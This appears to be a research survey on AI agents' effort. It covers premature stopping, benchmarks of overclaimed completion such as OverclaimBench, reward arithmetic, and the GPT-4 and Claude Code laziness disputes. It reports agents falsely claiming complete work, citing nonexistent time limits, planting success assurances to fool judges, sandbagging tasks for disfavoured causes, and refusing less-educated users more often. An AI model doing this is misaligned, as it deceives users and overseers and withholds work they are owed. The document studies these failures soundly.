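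We should therefore expect agents to persist too long when they can see a strict test failing and more attempts take little effort, and to stop too early when the grader misses omissions and further work takes a lot of effort. This fits Greenblatt's report that, in his experience, models try extremely hard on difficult tasks that are relatively easy to check.

The last two rows affect the choice of remedy. A small reward for admitting failure can stop an agent from persisting with a hopeless task, but it does not prevent early stopping under a partial grader. Raising that reward above 0.70 would favor honest reporting there too, but the agent would then also gain by giving up whenever its chance of success, after costs, was below that figure. Too much credit for "I don't know" causes the same problem on single questions.

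The difficulty of a task predicts false claims of success less well than how easily the work can be checked. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports more of these claims on easier tasks, where agents looked around only briefly before declaring themselves finished. This conflicts with Greenblatt's impression that hard tasks are the worst. But an easy task can also fail without any visible sign, so the result doesn't contradict the arithmetic.

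### How often agents stop too soon

Some agents declare their work finished too early, and others never declare it finished. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents had to build 104 complete software projects. Qwen3-Thinking declared itself finished within 100 turns on 49.0% of them, which the benchmark counts as stopping early. GPT-5 stopped early on only 13.4%, but on 84.5% it never declared itself finished. Claude Sonnet 4 made each error on at most 1.9% of projects, so neither is inevitable.

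In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents failed mostly by running out of time, but some stopped early. The grader gives partial credit, which shows how much those agents had done. When they stopped early, Kimi K2.6 had earned 0.11 of the full reward on average and Kimi K2.7 Code had earned 0.51. In 14 runs, an agent stopped with at least 0.75 of the full reward and plenty of time left. Those agents had already done most of the work, so they probably misjudged how much remained.

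*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients, and its agents stopped early more often than they ran out of actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 219 reached the limit on actions. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some work. Reviewers found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of these came from runs that had missed a required outcome. The paper mainly attributes the failures to agents not finding the route to a solution, so many of them may reflect inability rather than low effort.

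Early stopping seems much more common on larger jobs. *SkillHorizon* (2026) examined final answers that had failed its checks and counted the cases where the agent had completed less than a quarter of its goals and left over 60% of its allowance unused. These made up 2.4% of failures among the smallest tasks and 47.5% among the largest. The groups contained different tasks, so size may not be the only cause, but these agents had not run out of allowance.

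Smyth and colleagues designed OverclaimBench to compare what an agent reports with what it did. Twelve models each attempted five tasks 20 times. The tasks involved reviewing collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fit in each model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. An AI judge compared each report with a list of which files the agent had and hadn't read.

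| Model | Saw every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The rate was 93.6% for the GPT-5.6 models and 73% for the three Claude models. The forum user had found the reverse with earlier GPT models on other work.

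Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they had at least warned their users.

In a second experiment, six of the models produced more complete reviews when they were required to hand parts of the work to other agents, called subagents, than when they were forbidden to. Lack of ability therefore can't explain all the unread files. But 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. The rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work, because Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks after simpler collections had failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

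In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent said all changes were in place when the page's own forms still lacked the menu the user wanted.

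Many of these reports reflect mistakes more than low effort. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project. Errors like this still take time to fix. After users challenged a report, they needed a median of three more messages to sort out the problem, and the agent needed a median of 5.6 minutes of working time.

Developers now track the behaviour too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false completion claims in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behaviour in coding work.

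### Remedies

The most direct fix for a grader that tests only six of ten requirements is to test all ten. If that is impractical, the grader could test six chosen at random for each run. An agent that skipped one requirement would then fail 60% of the time, and it could no longer learn which four were safe to skip. Both fixes work only for requirements that somebody has written down and can test.

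A grader that reads the report also needs to see the work. Advani found that AI judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to simulate an agent's environment and learned to insert assurances of success into its output. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy didn't. Yang and colleagues' detector compares each claim in a report with the record of what the agent did. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, while the same underlying model given a one-line request caught 60%. About 9% of the detector's alarms were false. They suggest using such checks in training but haven't tried this.

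Smyth and colleagues describe how OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. On OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in nearly all the reviews they left incomplete. Nobody can say how much the training helped without a version of GPT-5.6 that lacked it. The result still fits the table of pay-offs, because OverclaimBench's tasks were long but possible, and rewarding a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks needn't change what it does on possible ones.

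Users can also make it harder for an agent to stop early. Greenblatt first told the model to work thoroughly, but it often didn't. A checklist helped more, as did a second agent that reviewed the work. He then blocked the model from exiting until it stated that it had completed the checklist, but this statement was sometimes false. When the reviewer found gaps, the model cited time constraints that didn't exist. Splitting the work into smaller tasks, with a planning agent that reassigned whatever was missing, mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too long on it.

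*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a stricter rule, requiring an agent to supply evidence that the work is complete before it can stop. When the work began incomplete, agents under this rule stopped without adequate evidence in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 under an ordinary controller. On three kinds of fault held back for the test, premature stops fell from 6 of 18 runs to none, but properly supported completions rose only from 30 to 31 of 36.

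Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, and he was most confident about early stopping. He expects it to persist on tasks where experts disagree about what a good result is, because developers can't build complete graders for those tasks.

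## Whether low-value requests get less effort

Greenblatt's agents cut corners mostly on large, difficult tasks. An assistant could put less effort into trivial requests for a different reason, if training taught it to save its effort for more important ones.

The usual rewards don't encourage a model to put less effort into low-value requests. If a developer scores each reply alone and uses the same scale for every request, a complete limerick for a birthday card and a complete tax calculation both earn 1. Group-relative training compares only answers to the same prompt, so it never compares the limerick's score with the tax calculation's.

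The scales can still differ unintentionally, because a reward model learns from raters, who may care less about thoroughness when the request is trivial. If raters prefer the thorough answer 90% of the time, the reward model will score it about 2.2 higher than the minimal answer. At 60%, the gap is only 0.4, so the incentive to be thorough is much weaker. But in the 60% case, raters have judged that thoroughness adds little, so the minimal answer may be close to what the user wants.

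### Paying for each token

A developer could deliberately make effort depend on value by multiplying the reward for success by the request's value, V, and charging a fixed price for each token:

reward = V · success − 0.0002 · tokens

Suppose the chance of success after n tokens is 1 − exp(−n/1000), so that each extra token helps less than the one before. The best length is the point at which one more token adds exactly as much expected reward as it costs:

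(V/1000) · exp(−n/1000) = 0.0002

n = 1000 · ln(5V)

At V = 1, the best answer is 1,609 tokens long and succeeds 80% of the time. At V = 0.25, it is 223 tokens long and succeeds only 20% of the time. At V = 0.2 or below, the gain from even the first token doesn't exceed the penalty for it, so the model does best by writing nothing.

The damage depends on how much work the request takes. The table compares this request with one that needs a tenth as many tokens for the same chance of success.

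| Value | Laborious request: tokens | Success | Easy request: tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,609 | 80% | 391 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 916 | 60% | 322 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 223 | 20% | 253 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 230 | 90% |

This reward does little to reduce effort on easy requests, even when their value is low. An assistant trained on it would probably still put full effort into a limerick, but might not into captions for 300 holiday photos.

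The model would also have to work out a request's value, V, from the prompt. If half of a set of requests are worth 1 and the other half 0.25, and the model can't tell them apart, its best policy is to treat them all as worth the average, 0.625. It then writes 1,139 tokens and succeeds 68% of the time on both kinds. Compared with a model that could tell them apart, it succeeds more often on the low-value requests and less often on the valuable ones.

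### Scaling the whole reward

A developer could instead multiply the entire reward by V and keep a KL penalty, which pulls the model towards its starting point. Under the formula in the background section, if a thorough answer scores 1 more than a minimal one, training multiplies its odds by exp(V/β). If β = 0.5 and the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives the thorough answer 88% of the time at V = 1 and 55% of the time at V = 0.1.

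This design makes the model only slightly more thorough on low-value requests, but it doesn't push the model towards minimal effort. The result therefore depends on how thorough the model was before training. A model that started out thorough 80% of the time would be thorough 83% of the time after training at V = 0.1. One that started at 20% would rise to 23%, compared with 65% at V = 1.

Standard group-relative training would cancel the effect of weighting rewards by a request's value, V, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1 also multiplies their standard deviation by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token from the weighted reward avoids this, because V then changes how much success counts relative to length within the group.

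### Sharing one budget

An agent may also have to split one limit on time or tokens among several requests. Suppose it has 2,000 tokens for two of the laborious requests above, one worth 1 and the other 0.25, and training adds up the rewards. The total expected reward is highest when the first request gets 1,693 tokens and the second gets 307, for success rates of 82% and 26%. With 6,000 tokens, the best split would give success rates of 98% and 90%. With 1,386 or fewer, the low-value request would get no tokens.

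An assistant that answers each user in a separate conversation has no such shared limit. An agent that works through a list of jobs in one run may have one, and it could sensibly neglect the minor jobs even if the reward did not penalize token use.

None of the rewards described in earlier sections is multiplied by the request's value to the user. *Honesty over Accuracy* comes closest, by suggesting a heavier penalty for wrong medical diagnoses than for wrong answers to homework. That changes when a model should decline, but not how much work it should do. Companies don't usually publish the complete rewards for their commercial assistants, so some may weight requests by value. Companies can also favour valuable requests without changing the reward, by including more of them in training.

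### Promised outcomes and plain exhortation

A model might work harder for some goals than for others even if its reward doesn't depend on their value. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

The researchers first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were political policies, and others involved saving a number of animals or a number of people of a given religion or nationality. The researchers used these choices to give each outcome a score. The further apart two outcomes' scores were, the more predictably the model chose the higher-scoring one. The scores correctly predicted about 94% of the choices that weren't used to calculate them, so each model's preferences were consistent.

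The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

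Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons. One added text stressing the competition's importance and urging the model to do well. Another called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". The last compared a competition that promised to fund a harmful cause with one that had no sponsor. The table shows how often the first entry in each comparison won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Overall |
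|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Exhortation or none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate was 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. The judges declared ties in 4,535 of the 8,400 comparisons, so the percentages are based on fewer than half of them. However, frequent ties would also be expected if the promised outcome made no difference.

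The result held up in several further checks. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change it, and they did no better work when told it could save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. The 10% of comparisons with the largest gap in preference had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate didn't rise steadily as the gap grew. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models because of the cost.

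Exhortation worked in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better than they did by default. It also lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and failure reports by 66. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, so the added length may explain some of the gain. This explanation fits the translations least well, since they became more fluent without getting much longer, but exhortation also helped them least. A default essay that loses to a more elaborate one may still do everything the user asked, so the 76.8% doesn't measure how often the models gave users less than they asked for.

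The harmful causes produced a more worrying kind of low effort. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose, and they removed outright refusals before the judging. The remaining entries were still worse than those written with no cause attached, especially the grant abstracts. Zhou and Ackerman compare this to sandbagging, or performing below one's ability. Unlike a refusal, a weak abstract gives the user no sign that the model could have done better. The experiment didn't vary the models' training, so it doesn't show whether safety rewards were responsible.

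### Models that report their own motivation

*Motivation in Large Language Models* concludes that models behave as if they have motivation, which seems to conflict with these results. In the study, five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. Their ratings were fairly stable when they were asked again. The ratings were high for tasks such as explaining code and low for tedious ones such as counting to a billion.

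The models tended to do better on the tasks they rated higher. The correlation between the ratings and an AI judge's scores for overall performance ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked about motivation. A correlation of 0.33 means the ratings account for about 11% of the variation in the scores.

These correlations compare different tasks, so they don't show that motivation affects the work. For example, a model gives a low rating to counting to a billion and also can't finish it. Tasks like this would produce a correlation even if the rating had no influence on how hard the model tried. The tasks fell into 15 categories, and category alone accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings.

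To test cause and effect, the researchers also added a sentence before each task. In one version, they told the model that the task was probably too difficult for it and that there was no point in trying hard. In another, they called the task meaningless. Both versions lowered the judge's ratings of effort and performance and shortened the answers. Attempts to increase motivation, including a promised reward of $1,000, had mixed effects across models. Threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain for every model except Llama 3.1.

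The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, explicit statements about effort changed the models' work, and promised rewards didn't reliably improve it. Telling a model there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it to do less, and Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation is close to telling it to do more. The effect of the threatened loss fits this account less well, but some of the extra effort may have been padding, and *Motivation in Large Language Models* tested older models.

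The studies also measured different things. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, a model's ratings predicted which of two tasks it would choose. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study also had consistent preferences between outcomes, but these didn't affect writing quality when the task stayed the same. Zhou and Ackerman cite similar results from Slama and colleagues, who found that preferences affected models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

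Preferences may therefore matter more when an agent can choose its own work. On average, the models rated the tasks they chose 12 points higher than the tasks they turned down, and they strongly avoided tasks that the prompt described as futile. An agent without time for every job on its list might skip the dull ones. Neither study tested this, and the prompt in the choice experiment told the models to pick one task.

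Rewards may not be the cause of any of these habits. People write a lot about boring jobs and often do them badly, so a model could have learned in its first stage of training to associate boring tasks with poor work. *Motivation in Large Language Models* leaves open which stage is responsible.

### Fewer reasoning tokens at high stakes

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they could check thought less when the stakes were high. We would expect the reverse if models saved their effort for important matters.

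In one study, 21 models acted as a manager who assigns projects either to a human worker or to an AI system. For each project, the prompt gave the difference in expected accuracy between the two, a figure for how much the human would enjoy the work, and a label of low, medium or high stakes for the organisation. Ten of the models reasoned before answering and allowed the researchers to count the tokens. Nine of these used fewer reasoning tokens when the stakes were high than when they were low, while Gemini 4 used more.

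The high-stakes decisions may have been easier. All 21 models gave accuracy more weight relative to enjoyment as the stakes rose. At high stakes, five of them always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. A model that ignores enjoyment has to compare the workers only on accuracy. All ten models used more tokens on projects where accuracy and enjoyment favored different workers, which suggests that token use depended on how hard the choice was.

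Collins and colleagues describe the token analysis as exploratory, and it covers only one kind of decision. The prompt invited the models to think briefly, which may have discouraged longer reasoning. These decisions also have no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the models chose worse when they used fewer tokens. The result is still evidence against a general rule that models work harder on tasks described as important.

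### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model could also judge a request's value by who makes it. If a developer weighted rewards by value, the model could learn to treat spelling mistakes or a mention of the user's schooling as signs that a request is worth less. Even without such weights, models might treat users differently because of patterns in their training text.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) examined how answers varied with a user's education, country of origin and English proficiency. They placed short biographies of users before multiple-choice questions that tested scientific knowledge and resistance to common misconceptions (described in Haq and Saldías, 2026, *Dialect vs Demographics*). They used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and the results first appeared in 2024.

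All three models were less accurate for users described as having less formal education or as non-native speakers of English, according to MIT News. Accuracy fell most for users described as both. Notebookcheck reports that Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% from control users, and that many of these refusals were condescending.

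These extra refusals are good evidence of under-service. The questions were the same and only the biography changed, so the model could answer many of the questions it refused. The lower accuracy is harder to interpret, because choosing a wrong option takes no less effort than choosing the right one, and the model may have been imitating the kind of answer that people with such a biography usually get. An ordinary outcome reward encourages neither the refusals nor the wrong answers, since a correct answer gets the same reward whoever asks.

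The pattern also varied between models. Among highly educated users, country of origin made little difference to how well GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed, but Claude 3 Opus did significantly worse for Iranians, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who’s asking*. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a medical version of Llama 3 predicted harmful drug reactions more accurately for people with less education than for postgraduates. Haq and Saldías found that, in two newer models, stating an identity could increase refusals, while writing the instruction in a dialect reduced them.

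Real users seldom provide a biography, but their writing can reveal similar information. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models changed their medical advice, salary recommendations and even factual answers in response to markers of identity in users' questions. An answer that varies with identity isn't necessarily a low-effort one, but a user who gets worse medical advice has similar grounds for complaint.

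For spoken questions, the differences seem small. *RedVox* (2026) compared how eight speech models responded to native and non-native speakers of English. Six gave non-native speakers worse responses by a statistically significant margin, but the difference was negligible for most models. The test measured whether the answers were safe and fair, not whether they were complete.

### Fluency in written requests

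In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) ran a larger experiment on how fluency affects ordinary writing tasks. They collected real prompts that users had written in Chinese, then had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They set the levels separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), each on a scale from 1 to 4.

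They gave 5,000 of these English prompts to 34 models with downloadable weights. An AI judge scored the answers out of 5. It also received a careful translation of the original prompt, so it could judge each answer by what the user had meant. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each one-point rise in an aspect of the prompt's fluency. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

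Some of this difference probably comes from missing information. The instructions for producing the lowest level of content called for vague or off-topic ideas. An assistant that receives a vague request can't know what the careful translation says, so a weaker answer isn't under-service. People who checked 100 translations rated how well the original meaning was preserved at 4.13 out of 5, so some of it may have been lost.

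Spelling and punctuation provide a better test because mistakes in them seldom obscure what the user wants. They had one of the larger effects on answer quality, even when Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. But in that comparison better grammar went with worse answers, which is hard to reconcile with a simple penalty for poor English. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.55.

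The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to match the prompt's vocabulary and organisation, so a poorly organised request led to a less well organised answer. The models may be adapting to the user's style, which could suit someone who wants an explanation in simple English. It is unhelpful for someone who wants help with a cover letter because their English is weak.

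None of these experiments tested whether rewards cause the differences between users. Haq and Saldías cite the nearest evidence, from Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models often score texts in African American Language lower and are about 4% less accurate on them. Training with such a reward model could discourage an assistant from writing in that dialect, but this doesn't show that the assistant would also give worse answers to people who use it. To test that, researchers could train copies of one model with and without the biased reward, then ask both the same questions in different dialects.

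## GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Code in 2026: two disputes over lazy answers

Users of a commercial assistant can see that its answers have become shorter or less complete, but they can't train copies of it with different rewards to find out why, as researchers can with a small model. In two well-known disputes, finding the cause depended largely on what the company chose to publish. OpenAI acknowledged complaints about GPT-4 but seems never to have explained what caused them. Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three product changes, none of which involved retraining the model.

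### GPT-4 and the winter break hypothesis

On 28 November 2023, Rohit Krishnan complained on X that GPT-4 had become lazy. It had responded that a file was too long to convert and had written only the first three lines of a table, according to Digital Trends. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, ran informal tests and thought such complaints might be right. He said the model could still do the tasks but prompted users to do the work themselves, according to CIO Dive. Many of the complaints were about incomplete code.

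OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's X account on 8 December that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that any laziness was unintentional, and that it was looking into a fix. In a follow-up post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, OpenAI added that a difference in behaviour might affect only some prompts and that people might take a long time to notice it.

These statements don't rule out a change in the model. If the model stayed the same after 11 November, it can't have got worse in December, but users may have been comparing it with the version it replaced. OpenAI also wrote that two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behaviour. Training is therefore a plausible cause, though this doesn't show that any particular reward was responsible. Rising standards, like those in the Chatbot Arena study, may also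 explain some of the complaints.

One person who replied to OpenAI's post wondered whether a model that knew the date would imitate people who work less in winter, an idea that became known as the winter break hypothesis. Three days later, the developer Rob Lynch published a test of it. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 954 times, with a system prompt that gave the month as May in half of the runs and December in the other half. The May answers were about 5% longer on average (4,298 versus 4,086), a difference that was very unlikely to arise by chance, by his statistical test.

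Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, couldn't reproduce Lynch's result with a sample of 240, according to Science Times (2023). Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630. Arawjo therefore had about a 95% chance of detecting a difference as large as Lynch's if he collected 240 answers for each month, or about 74% if he collected 240 in total. Either way, his failure to reproduce it is evidence against a stable effect of that size. He also thought the difference was too small for users to notice, as SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports. Answers were about 5% shorter, a much smaller change than a table that stops after three lines.

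Later research suggests how a result like Lynch's could arise even if a model's effort doesn't vary by season. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the system prompts of six models. Switching between two plausible dates changed the length of an answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Lynch used one prompt for each month, so his test can't separate the effect of December from the effect of any change to the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with the dates of 2024 and found no general trend over the year and no dates on which the models consistently did better. They measured accuracy, not length, but a general drop in effort in December would probably have lowered accuracy across the models.

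Some people suspected a financial motive. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* points out that a lazier chatbot would save OpenAI money, since longer answers need more computing power. That possible motive isn't evidence that the company deliberately made answers shorter.

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and reduce "laziness". In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*). Neither announcement explained what had gone wrong. The January version did worse than its predecessor on Aider's benchmark in one of two editing formats.

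The evidence weakly suggests that the model itself was the cause. Aider sends its own prompts to the model, so ChatGPT's system prompt can't have caused the placeholder comments that Aider counted in the November version. OpenAI also responded by releasing a new model. But neither fact shows whether a reward, the training examples or something else was responsible.

### Three changes to Claude Code

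Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits and lower token use |
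| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, because of a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster return to idle sessions |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less wordy output |

The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so its reasons for earlier edits stay available. It also caches text it has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires if the user is away for long. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning a single time whenever a user returned after more than an hour, since the system would have to reprocess the conversation anyway.

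Instead, once a session had been idle for that long, the software deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the software deleted even the current turn's reasoning. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also prevented the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

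The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added them because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. When it later removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, one evaluation showed that the limits had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The company doesn't explain why. Text between tool calls can include plans and checks, so a model that writes less of it may also plan less.

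This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check most of it. The company says that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the API was unaffected. It says it used training, among other methods, to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it attributes none of the decline to training.

### Why internal tests missed the problems

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* overstates when it concludes that Anthropic's internal tests caught none of the three problems, because they had shown that the medium effort setting gave slightly worse results on most tasks, with much less delay. The company judged this worthwhile but underestimated how much users would mind, and later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

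The bug was much harder to find because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An internal experiment and a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also made it harder to reproduce. The faulty code had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

Several weeks of testing showed no visible loss from the word limits, but the evaluations were too narrow. A small loss is also easy to miss. If a model completes 60% of its tasks, a drop of three percentage points reaches two standard errors only with about 2,100 independent runs of each version. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number.

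Many Anthropic employees were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic says more of its staff will now use the public build, and that it will test every system prompt change more broadly and release risky changes gradually.

### What users measured first

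Nine days before Anthropic published its explanation, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described an analysis apparently written by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. The analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. From late February into early March, the agent went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost immediately. It also made more mistakes, stopped too early more often and asked for permission it didn't need.

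Counts of what the agent did are better evidence than an impression that it had become lazy. But Laurenzo's analysis compared earlier and later sessions instead of rerunning the same tasks, so some of the change could reflect different work. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning from users without reducing it. Hiding the reasoning could explain why the logs contained less of it, but not why the agent read fewer files.

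Anthropic's explanation also doesn't fully fit the dates. The decline Laurenzo reported began in late February, but the default effort didn't change until 4 March. In early February, Opus 4.6 introduced a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason about each task, but Anthropic doesn't list it among the causes. Either something else contributed, or the first part of the decline was due to chance or a change in the work.

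Another user, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, complained of two weeks of sloppy work even though he had set the effort to its maximum. The lower default can't explain that, but the bug might, if those two weeks came shortly before Nolan's 14 April article.

As in 2023, users suspected that the company was saving computing power. Anthropic had suffered outages and tightened its limits at busy times, though it denied degrading its models to cope with demand. Less reasoning reduces both waiting time and cost, so Anthropic could have lowered the default for either reason. The bug is harder to explain as deliberate saving, because it made Anthropic process more text at full cost.

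The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* concludes that an apparent decline in a model often comes from the software around it. The Claude Code case supports this if Anthropic's account is right, but the GPT-4 case doesn't clearly support it because nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause.

### Effort settings and the choice of a default

An effort setting changes how much a model reasons without changing its weights. In an agent, it also changes how much the model plans and how many tools it uses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build such a setting. Qwen3 cuts off its reasoning when it reaches a budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were trained to follow effort keywords in the system prompt. Inkling's developers gave the model an effort value during reinforcement learning and penalized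 it for each token.

Some effort settings therefore select among habits that the model learned from length penalties. In the earlier formula, which rewarded success and subtracted a penalty for each token, lowering the penalty lengthens the best answer, just as raising the value of the request does. By changing the default setting, a company can get shorter answers without any new training, because the model has already learned to be brief.

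The same effort label can also have quite different effects. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that two gpt-oss models used almost the same number of reasoning tokens on arithmetic at low and high effort. They think the setting mainly limits how long the model may reason, while training determines how much it reasons about each problem. In the models Sun and colleagues studied, higher effort acted more like a multiplier, increasing the amount of work even on easy tasks. But the two studies also used different tasks. A sum may need so little reasoning that even a low limit has no effect, whereas an agent can nearly always run another check.

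A company choosing a default has to weigh quality against waiting time, cost and usage limits. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks at low effort, at $0.27 per attempt, and 90 at extra-high effort, at $1.24 per attempt. (The prices are Sun and colleagues' averages for GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks that it solved at every effort level, and the success rates are invented.) Over the 100 tasks, extra-high effort costs $97 more and completes ten more, or $9.70 per additional success. That is cheap if a failed task wastes an hour of a programmer's time. But a subscriber whose plan allows $100 of use would complete about 296 tasks at low effort and only about 73 at extra-high effort.

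No single default suits both users, so it matters whether people know about the setting and can change it. Anthropic announced medium effort in a message inside Claude Code and later made the control more visible, but most users kept the default. Some users complained that the company hadn't drawn attention to the change. At the time of Nolan's article, Pro subscribers couldn't change the setting in the desktop version of Claude.

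### When less effort is enough

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on maths, science, programming and terminal tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks, the cost rose about 4.5-fold and the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as it did at low effort, and needed 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

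Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. At extra-high effort, Sol solved five terminal tasks that it had failed at high effort, and failed eight that it had solved. Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per level, and repeated runs on another benchmark produced such losses at about the rate expected from chance. The result therefore shows that a user who pays for more effort can't count on a better answer, but not that more effort makes a model worse.

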